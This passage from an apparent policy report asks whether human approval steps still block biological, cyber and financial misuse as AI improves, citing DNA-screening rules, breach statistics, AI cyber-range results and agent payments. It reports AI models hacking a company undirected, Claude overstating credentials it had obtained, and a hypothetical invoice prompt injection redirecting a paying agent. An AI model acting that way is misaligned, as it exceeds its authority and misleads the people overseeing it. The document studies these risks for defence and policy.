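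Automating screening may still make the public safer. Cost is a major reason some companies do not screen, so more of them could adopt a cheaper check. Software backed by a hurried reviewer is an improvement at a supplier that does no screening, but it might weaken the check at one where experts already investigate each flagged order.

### The American policy of November 2026

For most of its history, screening has been voluntary. Suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on common safeguards, and the US government issued its first guidance in 2010. According to Rose and colleagues, the consortium's members represented most of the world market by 2024, but the labour of screening put them at a commercial disadvantage. That year the White House introduced a framework that tied federal research funding to the use of suppliers that screened. The framework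 relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they did so.

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. (Nucleic acids are DNA and the closely related molecule RNA.) NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the terms. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must:

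- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, using a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders to the authorities;
- keep its records for at least eight years.

NIST will write the standards and use simulated attacks to test screeners and suppliers. The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. The requirements take effect in stages and come into full force in October 2027.

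The reporting rule matters because a buyer who is only refused may try another supplier. Under NSTM-6, the screening service reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve. Investigators might then be able to connect one attempt with the next. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* likewise gives suppliers the job of detecting and denying suspicious orders, and governments the job of finding out whether a bad actor is behind them. Eight years of records could also help an investigation that starts long after delivery.

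Benchtop synthesisers need a different arrangement because no supplier is present when the laboratory makes its DNA. The policy requires the machine to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. The maker must still check who is buying the machine, but after the sale, software handles the routine approvals.

The penalties apply to buyers as well as suppliers. Violators can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding it. These penalties give universities a strong reason to supervise what their staff buy.

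### Who the rules cover

NSTM-6 applies only to buyers with federal funding, not to private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals, although it encourages suppliers to screen all orders. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. That is a share of research, and nobody knows what share of the risk of misuse comes from buyers without federal funding. Another weakness is that a later president can change NSTM-6 without asking Congress, because it is an executive policy.

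Two bipartisan bills would go further. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, in January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules for suppliers. Cotton's office lists the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies among the bill's supporters. The House bill is H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to merge the two into a law that covers every supplier selling to American or foreign customers, regardless of who funds the research. It hopes the law will pass early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

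The heads of four leading AI companies had asked for such a law before the White House acted. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter dated 4 June that the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) published and helped to organise, called on Congress to make screening mandatory within the session. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, along with the chief executives of two DNA manufacturers and a co-founder of Emerald Cloud Lab.

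The signatories described the evidence on AI's present contribution to biological threats as "genuinely mixed". They argued that AI is improving quickly and may erode the knowledge barriers that have held attackers back, and that screening is worthwhile whatever one believes about AI. This helps explain why Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, could sign alongside Altman and Amodei. The proposal would also require more of DNA suppliers than of AI developers, so AI companies could support it without taking on much themselves.

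Mehta and Hopkins report that the United Kingdom published voluntary guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a binding law covering every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the European Union, with fines of up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. A New Zealand bill that would make screening compulsory has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

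American rules can also have some effect abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that buyers in the United States make 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, so many foreign suppliers have a commercial reason to comply. NSTM-6 uses that influence only when the American buyer has federal funding. A law covering the whole market would give foreign suppliers a much stronger reason to comply.

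### How much protection to expect

Supporters think screening is worth the money. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect a similar return in the United States. Any such ratio depends on a guess about how many attacks screening would prevent. The case for making screening compulsory is firmer. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* notes that suppliers bear the costs while society as a whole gets the security, so even a company that believes in screening has too little incentive to pay for it.

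Most prominent critics of NSTM-6 want more protection. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in *Science*, gives the views of three American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money for the large amount of work it must do quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy but objects to its vague wording and its restriction to federally funded researchers. Both had signed the June letter.

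Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University calls screening necessary but only one tool among many, because synthetic DNA is not the only possible source of a dangerous pathogen. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. If she is right about other sources, buying synthetic DNA is not strictly a mandatory step, though specialists often call it a chokepoint. Christine Wormuth, who heads NTI and signed the June letter, likewise treats screening as one layer of defence among several. Screening is still useful, because an attacker who has to take a harder route is more likely to fail.

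Other researchers worry about the burden on honest laboratories. In *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight*, Gillum and Moritz fear that rules of this kind will overload institutions with few resources and produce oversight that looks thorough on paper but adds little security. Esvelt also expects NSTM-6 to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. Mehta and Hopkins worry that large suppliers will gain an advantage over small ones because they can more easily afford to comply.

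Delays would also affect some customers more than others. Acelas and colleagues note that a well-documented scientist is quick to verify, whereas a student, a new company or a researcher at a little-known institution may wait longer, and that this could hurt poorer countries most. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), who support screening, set goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that include keeping DNA cheap and easy for legitimate customers to obtain, and having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers. Human review is the slow and expensive part of screening, so meeting both goals will probably mean giving more of that review to software.

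## Do damaging cyberattacks still need someone to click?

A cyberattacker needs no laboratory or supplier, so nobody has to approve an order. The human step people usually have in mind is the victim's. In *phishing*, the attacker sends a message that tricks someone into opening a file, following a link or giving away a password. Other attackers use passwords they have bought or stolen. The password may have been exposed months earlier, perhaps in a leak at another company, and its owner does nothing on the day of the attack.

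An attacker can also exploit a flaw in software. Some flaws can be exploited only when a user opens a file, but a flaw in an internet-facing machine may need no action from anyone at the victim organisation. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack spread between Windows computers through such a flaw and reached about 150 countries within days, although Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. The UK's National Audit Office estimated that the attack led to more than 19,000 cancelled hospital appointments in England. Attackers could therefore cause serious damage without a click well before today's AI models existed, but AI can change how many attackers are able to do so.

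### What the breach statistics count

Verizon, the American telecommunications company, publishes the best-known count of how intrusions start. Its 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 data breaches from November 2024 to October 2025 (Positive Technologies, *Verizon DBIR 2026*, 2026). Of these, 31% began with a software flaw (Verizon, 2026), up from 20% a year earlier (Infosecurity Magazine, *Verizon DBIR*). Stolen usernames and passwords had led the list throughout the report's 19 years, but this time they were the starting point for only 13% of breaches (eSecurity Planet, *2026 Verizon DBIR*).

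The same edition finds a "human element" in 62% of breaches, a category that covers more than attackers fooling people. Verizon's 2023 edition counted mistakes, misuse of access by insiders, stolen credentials and the manipulation of staff. By 2024 the category had become a "non-malicious human element", which excludes insiders who abuse their access on purpose. The Cloud Security Alliance reports it at 68% for that year. It includes mistakes such as emailing customer records to the wrong address, even though no attacker took part.

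The 62% also covers human involvement at any point in a breach, whereas the 31% covers only the first step. For example, CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that attackers used credentials as the first step in 13% of breaches, but at some point in 39%. A breach that began with a software flaw can also be among the 62%, so it makes no sense to add the two figures or treat them as alternatives.

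The 31% matters more for judging whether attackers can do without a person's mistake. It understates how often they could, because it counts only the route they chose. If every employee became immune to phishing, some attackers would switch to exploiting flaws, which is why Anterola and colleagues put the two behind an OR gate, where either is enough. AI probably explains little of the recent rise. Verizon says its data predate the latest models, and its researchers think organisations' growing failure to keep up with fixes contributed more than AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

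### How well people resist a false message

Phishing is still common, so it matters how reliably people refuse to click. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports an experiment at UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. During eight months of 2023, the security staff sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten. They randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Employees in four of the groups saw some form of training whenever they clicked, and those in the fifth saw only an error page.

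Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often, on average, than untrained ones. How recently someone had completed the hospital's compulsory annual course made no detectable difference. By the end of the study, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once. The wording of the message mattered far more than training. The least successful email fooled 1.8% of its recipients, and the most successful fooled 30.8%.

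One reason for the small effect is that few people absorbed the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and users formally completed fewer than a quarter. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later message, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Better training might therefore achieve more than the hospital's did, if employers could get staff to finish it.

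These numbers overstate the danger in one respect, because the hospital had set its email filters to let the test messages through, and filters stop many real ones. A click alone is also not a breach. But an attacker can email every employee and needs only one to respond, just as one careless supplier of a dangerous material is enough among ten. Even the least successful message, which went to 4,931 people, drew about 90 clicks. If each of 20 employees has a 12% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is about 92%. Lowering each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points reduces that only to about 89%.

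AI has made it easier to write a convincing phishing message. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent 101 participants one of four kinds of email. Generic phishing emails drew clicks from 12% of recipients, compared with 54% for emails tailored to the recipient by human experts, 54% for those tailored by AI alone, and 56% for those tailored by AI with a person's help. With roughly 25 people per group, the true rates for AI and experts could easily differ by 20 points, so the study can't establish that AI equals an expert. But the gap between generic and tailored emails is too large to be chance, and AI can tailor an email to every employee, while an expert would only have time for a few.

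So the click fails as a chokepoint twice over. Attackers have routes around it, and the person who clicks usually hasn't noticed any danger to refuse. (Payment fraud is a different case, because there the victim's own transfer is the harm.)

### What is left for the attacker to do

Attackers used to need their own skilled people, but this requirement has weakened quickly. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used the company's model Claude to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

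Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and built the software that directed Claude. They then stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign, to approve the move from surveying a network to breaking in, authorise the use of stolen credentials and decide what data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

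Those approvals protected nobody, because the attackers themselves gave them. They were also needed partly because Claude was unreliable. It sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Its evidence comes only from its own model's activity, and a share of effort is a poor measure of importance, since choosing a target takes a minute and determines everything that follows. But an attacker who uses a person only to catch mistakes will stop doing so once the mistakes become rare.

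The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, a small and weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy, working with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no weak path for models to find. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber defence, helped to review its design.

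AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
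| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | none | – | – |

The models received an objective and worked out everything else, including some original security research. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, a level it defines partly by what a model can do "without human intervention".

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. A setup error also gave the models better starting access than AISI had intended. The network was small and lacked the cloud services that most companies now rely on. A good security team might well have caught the models during those 15 hours, but the test didn't measure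 how often that would happen.

The simulated company also had no real users for the models to deceive, which makes the result unusually clear on whether an attack needs someone to click. The models took over a hardened network without anyone acting on the victim's side, or on the attacker's side after the start.

Somebody still had to choose the target and start the run, but even that isn't always a person's decision. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had hacked another company with nobody directing them to do so, as ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) recounts. (Whether a system could then keep itself running on other computers is a separate matter.)

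### The company that runs the model

An attacker who uses a commercial model does depend on one outsider with a reason to refuse, the model's developer. Anthropic banned the espionage group's accounts as it found them and warned the organisations affected. A developer is the nearest thing to a gatekeeper in this pathway, because it can watch for attacks across all its customers and has far more to lose than an employee reading email. AISI's test did not measure how well developers stop attackers, because the safeguards were off.

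Attackers can avoid company monitoring, however, because anyone can download an open model and run it on their own machines, where no company can see what they ask of it. In late November 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and attributed this partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said none of the weaknesses involved were new.

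Open models trail the best commercial ones. In 2025 AISI measured the gap on cyber tasks at six to ten months. It later found that the gap had narrowed, but warned that this didn't predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps in capability. If they do, a developer's refusal delays an attacker by months, which is still useful if defenders spend that time fixing their systems.

### Defenders still wait for people

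Once somebody finds a flaw, the software's maker has to write a fix and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. AI has sped up the writing of fixes. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. Each update then waits for an administrator to install it.

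Organisations are slow to install fixes. WannaCry hit so many of them because they had not installed a fix released two months earlier. The median time to install a fix was 32 days in the previous edition of Verizon's DBIR and has since risen, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*. Positive Technologies reports that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers already exploit. A model working at GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace could complete the Zero Energy range about 50 times in 32 days. This gives only a rough idea of the difference in speed, since a known flaw and a whole network are different problems.

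Administrators have reasons to install updates slowly. A bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Careful organisations therefore test a fix before installing it everywhere. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that an NCSC official argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. For most software, automatic updates are still the safer choice. Society would mostly be better off without the human step of installing updates, because it delays the defence and gives no one a chance to refuse the attack.

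### What would make an attack catastrophic

Most breaches, even very large ones, are nowhere near a catastrophe. To kill many people, an attack would have to make dangerous machinery do physical damage, or cut off essentials such as electricity or clean water over a wide area for longer than reserves last. Models have become better at the skills such attacks require. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an updated Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated industrial control system in three of ten tries. The NCSC's chief expects attacks using AI on British critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, NCSC, 2026). Taking over the controlling computers may not cause a disaster, though, because many physical systems have protections that don't depend on those computers.

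The simplest protections are mechanical. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure is too high, and a fuse melts when the current is too high. Neither receives instructions, so an intruder has nothing to change. The *Guide to Operational Technology Security* (2023) from the US standards institute NIST tells analysts to consider such non-digital features, including valves and breakers that staff can work by hand, when they judge how much harm an attack could do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and expects a reactor with computerised safety systems to have manual controls that are independent of them.

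Some safety systems are themselves vulnerable to cyberattack. Many chemical plants use a second set of computers to shut the process down in an emergency, and in 2017 attackers reached these computers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down safely, apparently because the attackers had made a mistake. Mechanical devices protect particular pieces of equipment from particular failures, as when a relief valve stops a tank from bursting, but they can't keep a city supplied with power.

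Utilities rely on people to restore power after a cyberattack. In December 2015, attackers who had used phishing to get into Ukrainian power companies' networks months earlier cut electricity to about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. In *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025), American agencies led by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advise operators to keep the ability to run their systems manually and to practise doing so.

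These crews are not a chokepoint in the sense used here, because the attacker doesn't need their consent and they can't prevent the outage. But the outage becomes a catastrophe only if they also fail to restore power in time, so they make the worst outcomes less likely. People can also make things worse. In 2021, criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company itself stopped the pipeline as a precaution, and petrol stations in several states ran out of fuel.

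A widespread attack would test the limits of manual operation. Crews can visit a few dozen substations in a night, but perhaps not several thousand, and neighbouring utilities can't lend staff if attackers have hit them too. An AI system that runs many attacks at once makes such widespread damage more likely than it was when each attack took a team of specialists. Some services also have little or no manual mode. A hospital can go back to paper and treat fewer patients, but nobody can route mobile phone calls or run a cloud data centre by hand. Operators who automate a site also tend to reduce its staff, so even where equipment can still be worked by hand, the people who knew how to do it may have retired.

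## Does large-scale theft still need someone to pay or sign?

Theft is rarely a catastrophe in itself. Criminals stole almost £1.3 billion through payment fraud in Britain in 2025, according to UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association. Such losses ruin some victims but come to less than £20 per resident. The greater danger is what stolen money can buy. In 2024 a United Nations panel on North Korean sanctions reported one government's estimate that North Korea pays for 40% of its work on weapons of mass destruction through illicit cyber activity. Outsiders can't check that figure, but American investigators blame North Korea for some of the biggest bank and cryptocurrency thefts of the past decade.

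A failure across a whole payment system could itself be a catastrophe, because people couldn't buy food or receive wages while it lasted. Most thieves would want to avoid this, since they need a working system to spend the money. But thefts from a great many accounts at once might cause it by accident, if banks had to suspend transfers while they worked out which balances were right.

In *authorised push payment (APP) fraud*, a fraudster deceives victims into sending money themselves. In unauthorised fraud, the thief moves the money with a stolen card, password or key. The victim's own software can now also move it under a *standing authorisation*, which is advance permission for an AI agent to act many times without asking again.

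APP fraud needs a person to pay by definition, but theft in general does not. Unauthorised fraud accounted for £703.4 million of the British losses in 2025, and APP fraud for £576.4 million. If everyone whom fraudsters asked to send money had refused, that would have prevented at most 45% of the total. (Some victims of unauthorised fraud also helped unknowingly, for example by giving away a one-time passcode.)

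### Bangladesh Bank, Arup and Bybit

In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 payment orders, totalling about $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held part of the country's reserves. The New York Fed carried out five of them, worth $101 million. Its staff held the other 30 for questions, reportedly because an address in the orders happened to contain a word that was also on a sanctions list. Another bank handling one of the five payments queried the recipient's misspelt name, and that $20 million came back. The other $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines.

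The orders carried valid credentials, so a check of the credentials alone would have passed all 35. Most of the money was saved because people at other banks could hold a payment and ask about it. These gatekeepers could refuse a payment, but they noticed the theft because of a coincidence and a spelling mistake, and thieves who use AI to write their messages will make fewer spelling mistakes.

Arup, a British engineering firm, lost about US$25 million in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the firm's finance chief in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but made 15 transfers after joining a video call with faked versions of the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee discovered the fraud after checking with head office.

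This employee was suspicious and could have stopped the whole theft by refusing. The call removed the suspicion because the thieves controlled both the request and the evidence for it. They didn't control head office, and the money would have been saved if the employee had checked with head office a few days earlier.

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in ether from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time. Several authorised people had to sign before money could leave the wallet, and they did. Their screens showed a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, but the instruction they approved gave the thieves control of the wallet. Investigators traced the false display to a compromise at the supplier of the signing software.

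The extra signatures at Bybit added little protection because all the signers relied on the same false display. Nobody at Bybit ignored a warning or took a bribe. The display showed the signers a transfer they had no reason to refuse and hid the one they were authorising.

### Giving banks a reason to refuse

Losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud in Britain are still rising. In 2025 they were 19% higher than the year before, across 248,070 cases. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports APP losses of £316 million for the first half of 2026, up 22% on the same period of 2025, while unauthorised losses fell by 2%. The average APP case in 2025 cost about £2,300, but investment fraud, where victims believe they are buying an asset, averaged nearly £15,000.

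British banks have several ways to interrupt a payment like this. A service called Confirmation of Payee compares the name the customer has entered with the name on the receiving account. It can reveal a wrong name, but not a false reason for paying. Since October 2024, banks have also been allowed to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Some banks have specialist staff who talk to customers during a scam and try to persuade them to stop, which the industry calls "breaking the spell".

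Refund rules that began in the same month give banks a financial reason to do all this. Banks must refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The rules protect individuals, charities and very small businesses. They apply only to transfers between UK accounts and exclude grossly negligent customers, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*.

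The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned an outside review of the first year. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that APP fraud over Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, was about 21% lower by value than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Banks refunded 65% of all APP losses, up from 54%. The PSR puts the share at 97% for claims that the rules cover. The regulator found no evidence for critics' prediction that customers would become reckless because they expected a refund.

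Frontier's finding of a fall is compatible with UK Finance's rising totals for 2025 because UK Finance counts a case when the bank closes it, while Frontier counts it when the scam took place. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the cases closed in 2025 began before the rules did. This delay explains less as time passes, though, and losses were still rising in the first half of 2026. Fraud may be growing again, or it may have moved to payments that the rules don't cover. Which? (2026), a consumer group, points to sharp increases in international transfers and transfers within a single bank, both outside the scheme. Frontier estimates that yearly losses from international APP fraud rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025, offsetting more than half of the fall in domestic losses.

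Frontier also had no comparison group, because the rules applied to every bank at once. Its main evidence that the rules caused the fall is that fraud fell most at the banks where it had been worst. Some of that could be because extreme figures tend to move back towards the average. Interviews strengthen the case. One firm said the prospect of paying refunds was the main reason for a new programme that included holding risky payments, and its losses were about half of what it had forecast. Frontier did not evaluate Confirmation of Payee or the law on delays, so how much they contributed is unknown.

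The thief keeps the money even when the victim is refunded. If the concern is what thieves might fund with stolen money, the £73 million reduction matters much more than the higher refund rate.

### Permission given in advance

All these safeguards assume that a person decides to make each payment. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and shop, and on 13 November 2026 the company gave them a way to pay. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that the agent never sees the user's card details and that every purchase requires a security check. In this check, the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves with something like a fingerprint or face scan, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026).

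So a person still approves each purchase, but OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set limits on spending, category or time period, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). If they do, the change could spread quickly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's competing agent, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

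Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is designed for purchases that users delegate to AI agents. It records the user's instructions in a *mandate*, a digital record with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. A user who is present signs for a particular basket of goods, while one who will be away signs a set of conditions, such as a maximum price, and the agent can buy once something meets them. In the second case, the user authorises a payment without knowing when it will happen or, sometimes, who will receive it.

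Permissions can also outlast the task they were meant for. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using access to the shop's checkout that the user gave it weeks earlier. The shop sees a valid permission but not the instruction. Luitel wants every purchase to carry proof of the task behind it, with limits that the shop and payment company can check. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, but Luitel notes that it wouldn't expressly require proof that connects different companies' records.

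Open Banking (2026) finds less fraud in variable recurring payments, which British customers approve in advance within limits, than in single immediate payments, which they approve at the time. But customers have mostly used variable recurring payments to move money between their own accounts, so thieves have had few chances to become the recipient. Thieves have many more chances when an AI agent chooses whom to pay.

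### The invoice example

Arzu Abbasova's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the British security think tank RUSI, argues that fraudsters increasingly need to fool only the software that people rely on. After the shoe brand Russell & Bromley closed its website, fraudsters set up copies of it, and in June a scam-checking service reported that ChatGPT was including some of the copies in its answers to shoppers. The shopper still had to pay in that case. Abbasova then considers a hypothetical case in which no person makes the payment.

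A very small business lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends the business an invoice containing hidden instructions to use new bank details, a trick known as *prompt injection*. The agent follows them, and the business loses the money. The owner hasn't clicked on anything or approved this particular payment.

One of two routes to a refund in British law is under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, which require a bank to promptly refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. But customers can consent to payments in advance without approving each one, and the bank can argue that the customer did this by setting up the agent. The customer can reply that permission to settle a supplier's invoice did not cover paying a thief. The regulations don't make clear how far the consent extends.

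The business could also seek a refund under the scheme for authorised push payment (APP) fraud. It is small enough to qualify, but the scheme defines a scam as an attempt to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into sending money, and this fraudster deceived a program. The owner might argue that deceiving the agent amounts to deceiving the business, as deceiving a human bookkeeper would, but the rules don't settle that either.

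The owner's two claims also conflict, because one depends on not having consented and the other on having consented because of a deception. The bank can consistently answer both by saying that the owner consented and nobody deceived them, so a victim of obvious fraud could end up with no refund.

A slightly different permission could change the result. The table lists the likely strength of each claim, inferred from the wording of the rules.

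| What the owner allowed the agent to do | Claim that the payment was unauthorised | Claim for APP fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Pay listed suppliers at bank details the owner has verified | Strong, because the agent went outside the permission | Doubtful, because no person was deceived |
| Pay any invoice below £1,000 | Weaker, because the permission seems to cover the payment | Doubtful, for the same reason |
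| Prepare payments for the owner to approve one by one | Weak, because the owner approved this payment | Strong, because the fraudster deceived the owner |

The narrow permission in the first row would protect better if the bank enforced it, because an agent that has been fooled can break a limit given only to the agent. The bank would have rejected the payment to the unfamiliar account, and there would be no loss to dispute.

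Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons also thinks the core issue is deciding when an agent has exceeded the payer's authority, whether through an error or in pursuit of its goal. He adds that customers must keep to the terms of their account, so a bank might argue that giving an agent access broke those terms.

In July 2026 the British government asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for payments by agents, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*. In November the Financial Conduct Authority asked firms to consider whether to accept such payments at all and what liabilities they would take on by doing so, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). Neither step decides who bears the owner's loss. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to consult on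 its refund rules in December, but mainly to make refunds more consistent between banks (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

### What spending limits can and can't do

Six large banks warned in September that AI shopping agents could bring new fraud, privacy and payment risks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). In October, RUSI reports, JPMorgan Chase head Jamie Dimon raised the danger of "rogue agents" and said customers should know what a "liability transfer" could mean for them. The law firm Freshfields (2026) says banks could also face a large total bill if regulators extended the equal split of refund costs to agents, because agents can authorise many payments quickly.

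Customers who buy through an AI agent could lose protection they have now. British law often makes a credit card company share responsibility when a seller fails to deliver, but the consumer group Which? warns that card companies may claim this no longer applies if the agent acts as a middleman.

Companies that build these systems reply that signed mandates and spending limits keep the user in control. GoCardless' *AI Adoption Plan* argues that identity, mandate, consent and revocability separate an agent that acts on your behalf from one that acts instead of you. GoCardless is a payment company and stands to gain if agents become widely used, but a review for the Financial Conduct Authority reached a similar conclusion. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary, consumers must be able to give agents authority that is limited, verifiable and revocable.

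Limits control how much one customer can lose, but they do much less to ensure that the agent spends the money well. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives the example of an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. The agent stays within its limit, every seller delivers, and a signed mandate would prove only that the user authorised the spending. Wagman still considers an agent that has to ask every time "a faster checkout button, not an agent", and so expects and welcomes the end of approval for each purchase.

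She proposes deciding in advance who pays for such failures, perhaps whoever could have prevented them at the lowest cost. The card industry similarly made companies that hadn't adopted chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. The British refund rules work in much the same way, and Frontier's findings suggest that this approach can change what banks do. With agents, the party able to prevent failures at the lowest cost might be the developer, since only the developer can fix the model.

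Spending limits also apply to each customer separately, but everyone who uses a popular agent is exposed to the same weaknesses. If one trick worked on two million agents, each with £200 left to spend, the loss could reach £400 million, more than all British APP fraud in the first half of 2026. The thieves at Arup, by contrast, had to stage a video call to fool one employee. Banks would probably notice a flood of payments to new accounts, and the developer could suspend every copy of the agent at once, but a person or monitoring software would have to act within hours.

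### Contracts that pay out automatically

Some software pays out money without a customer, signer or bank officer approving each transaction. One example is a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain (the shared record behind a cryptocurrency) that can hold money and release it when its coded conditions are met. If a mistake in the code lets the wrong person meet those conditions, the program pays that person.

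In December 2025 Anthropic published a study of whether AI agents could find and exploit such mistakes. The researchers collected 405 contracts that people had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and had ten AI models attack copies of them on a simulated blockchain. Together, the models succeeded against 207 contracts and took $550 million in simulated funds.

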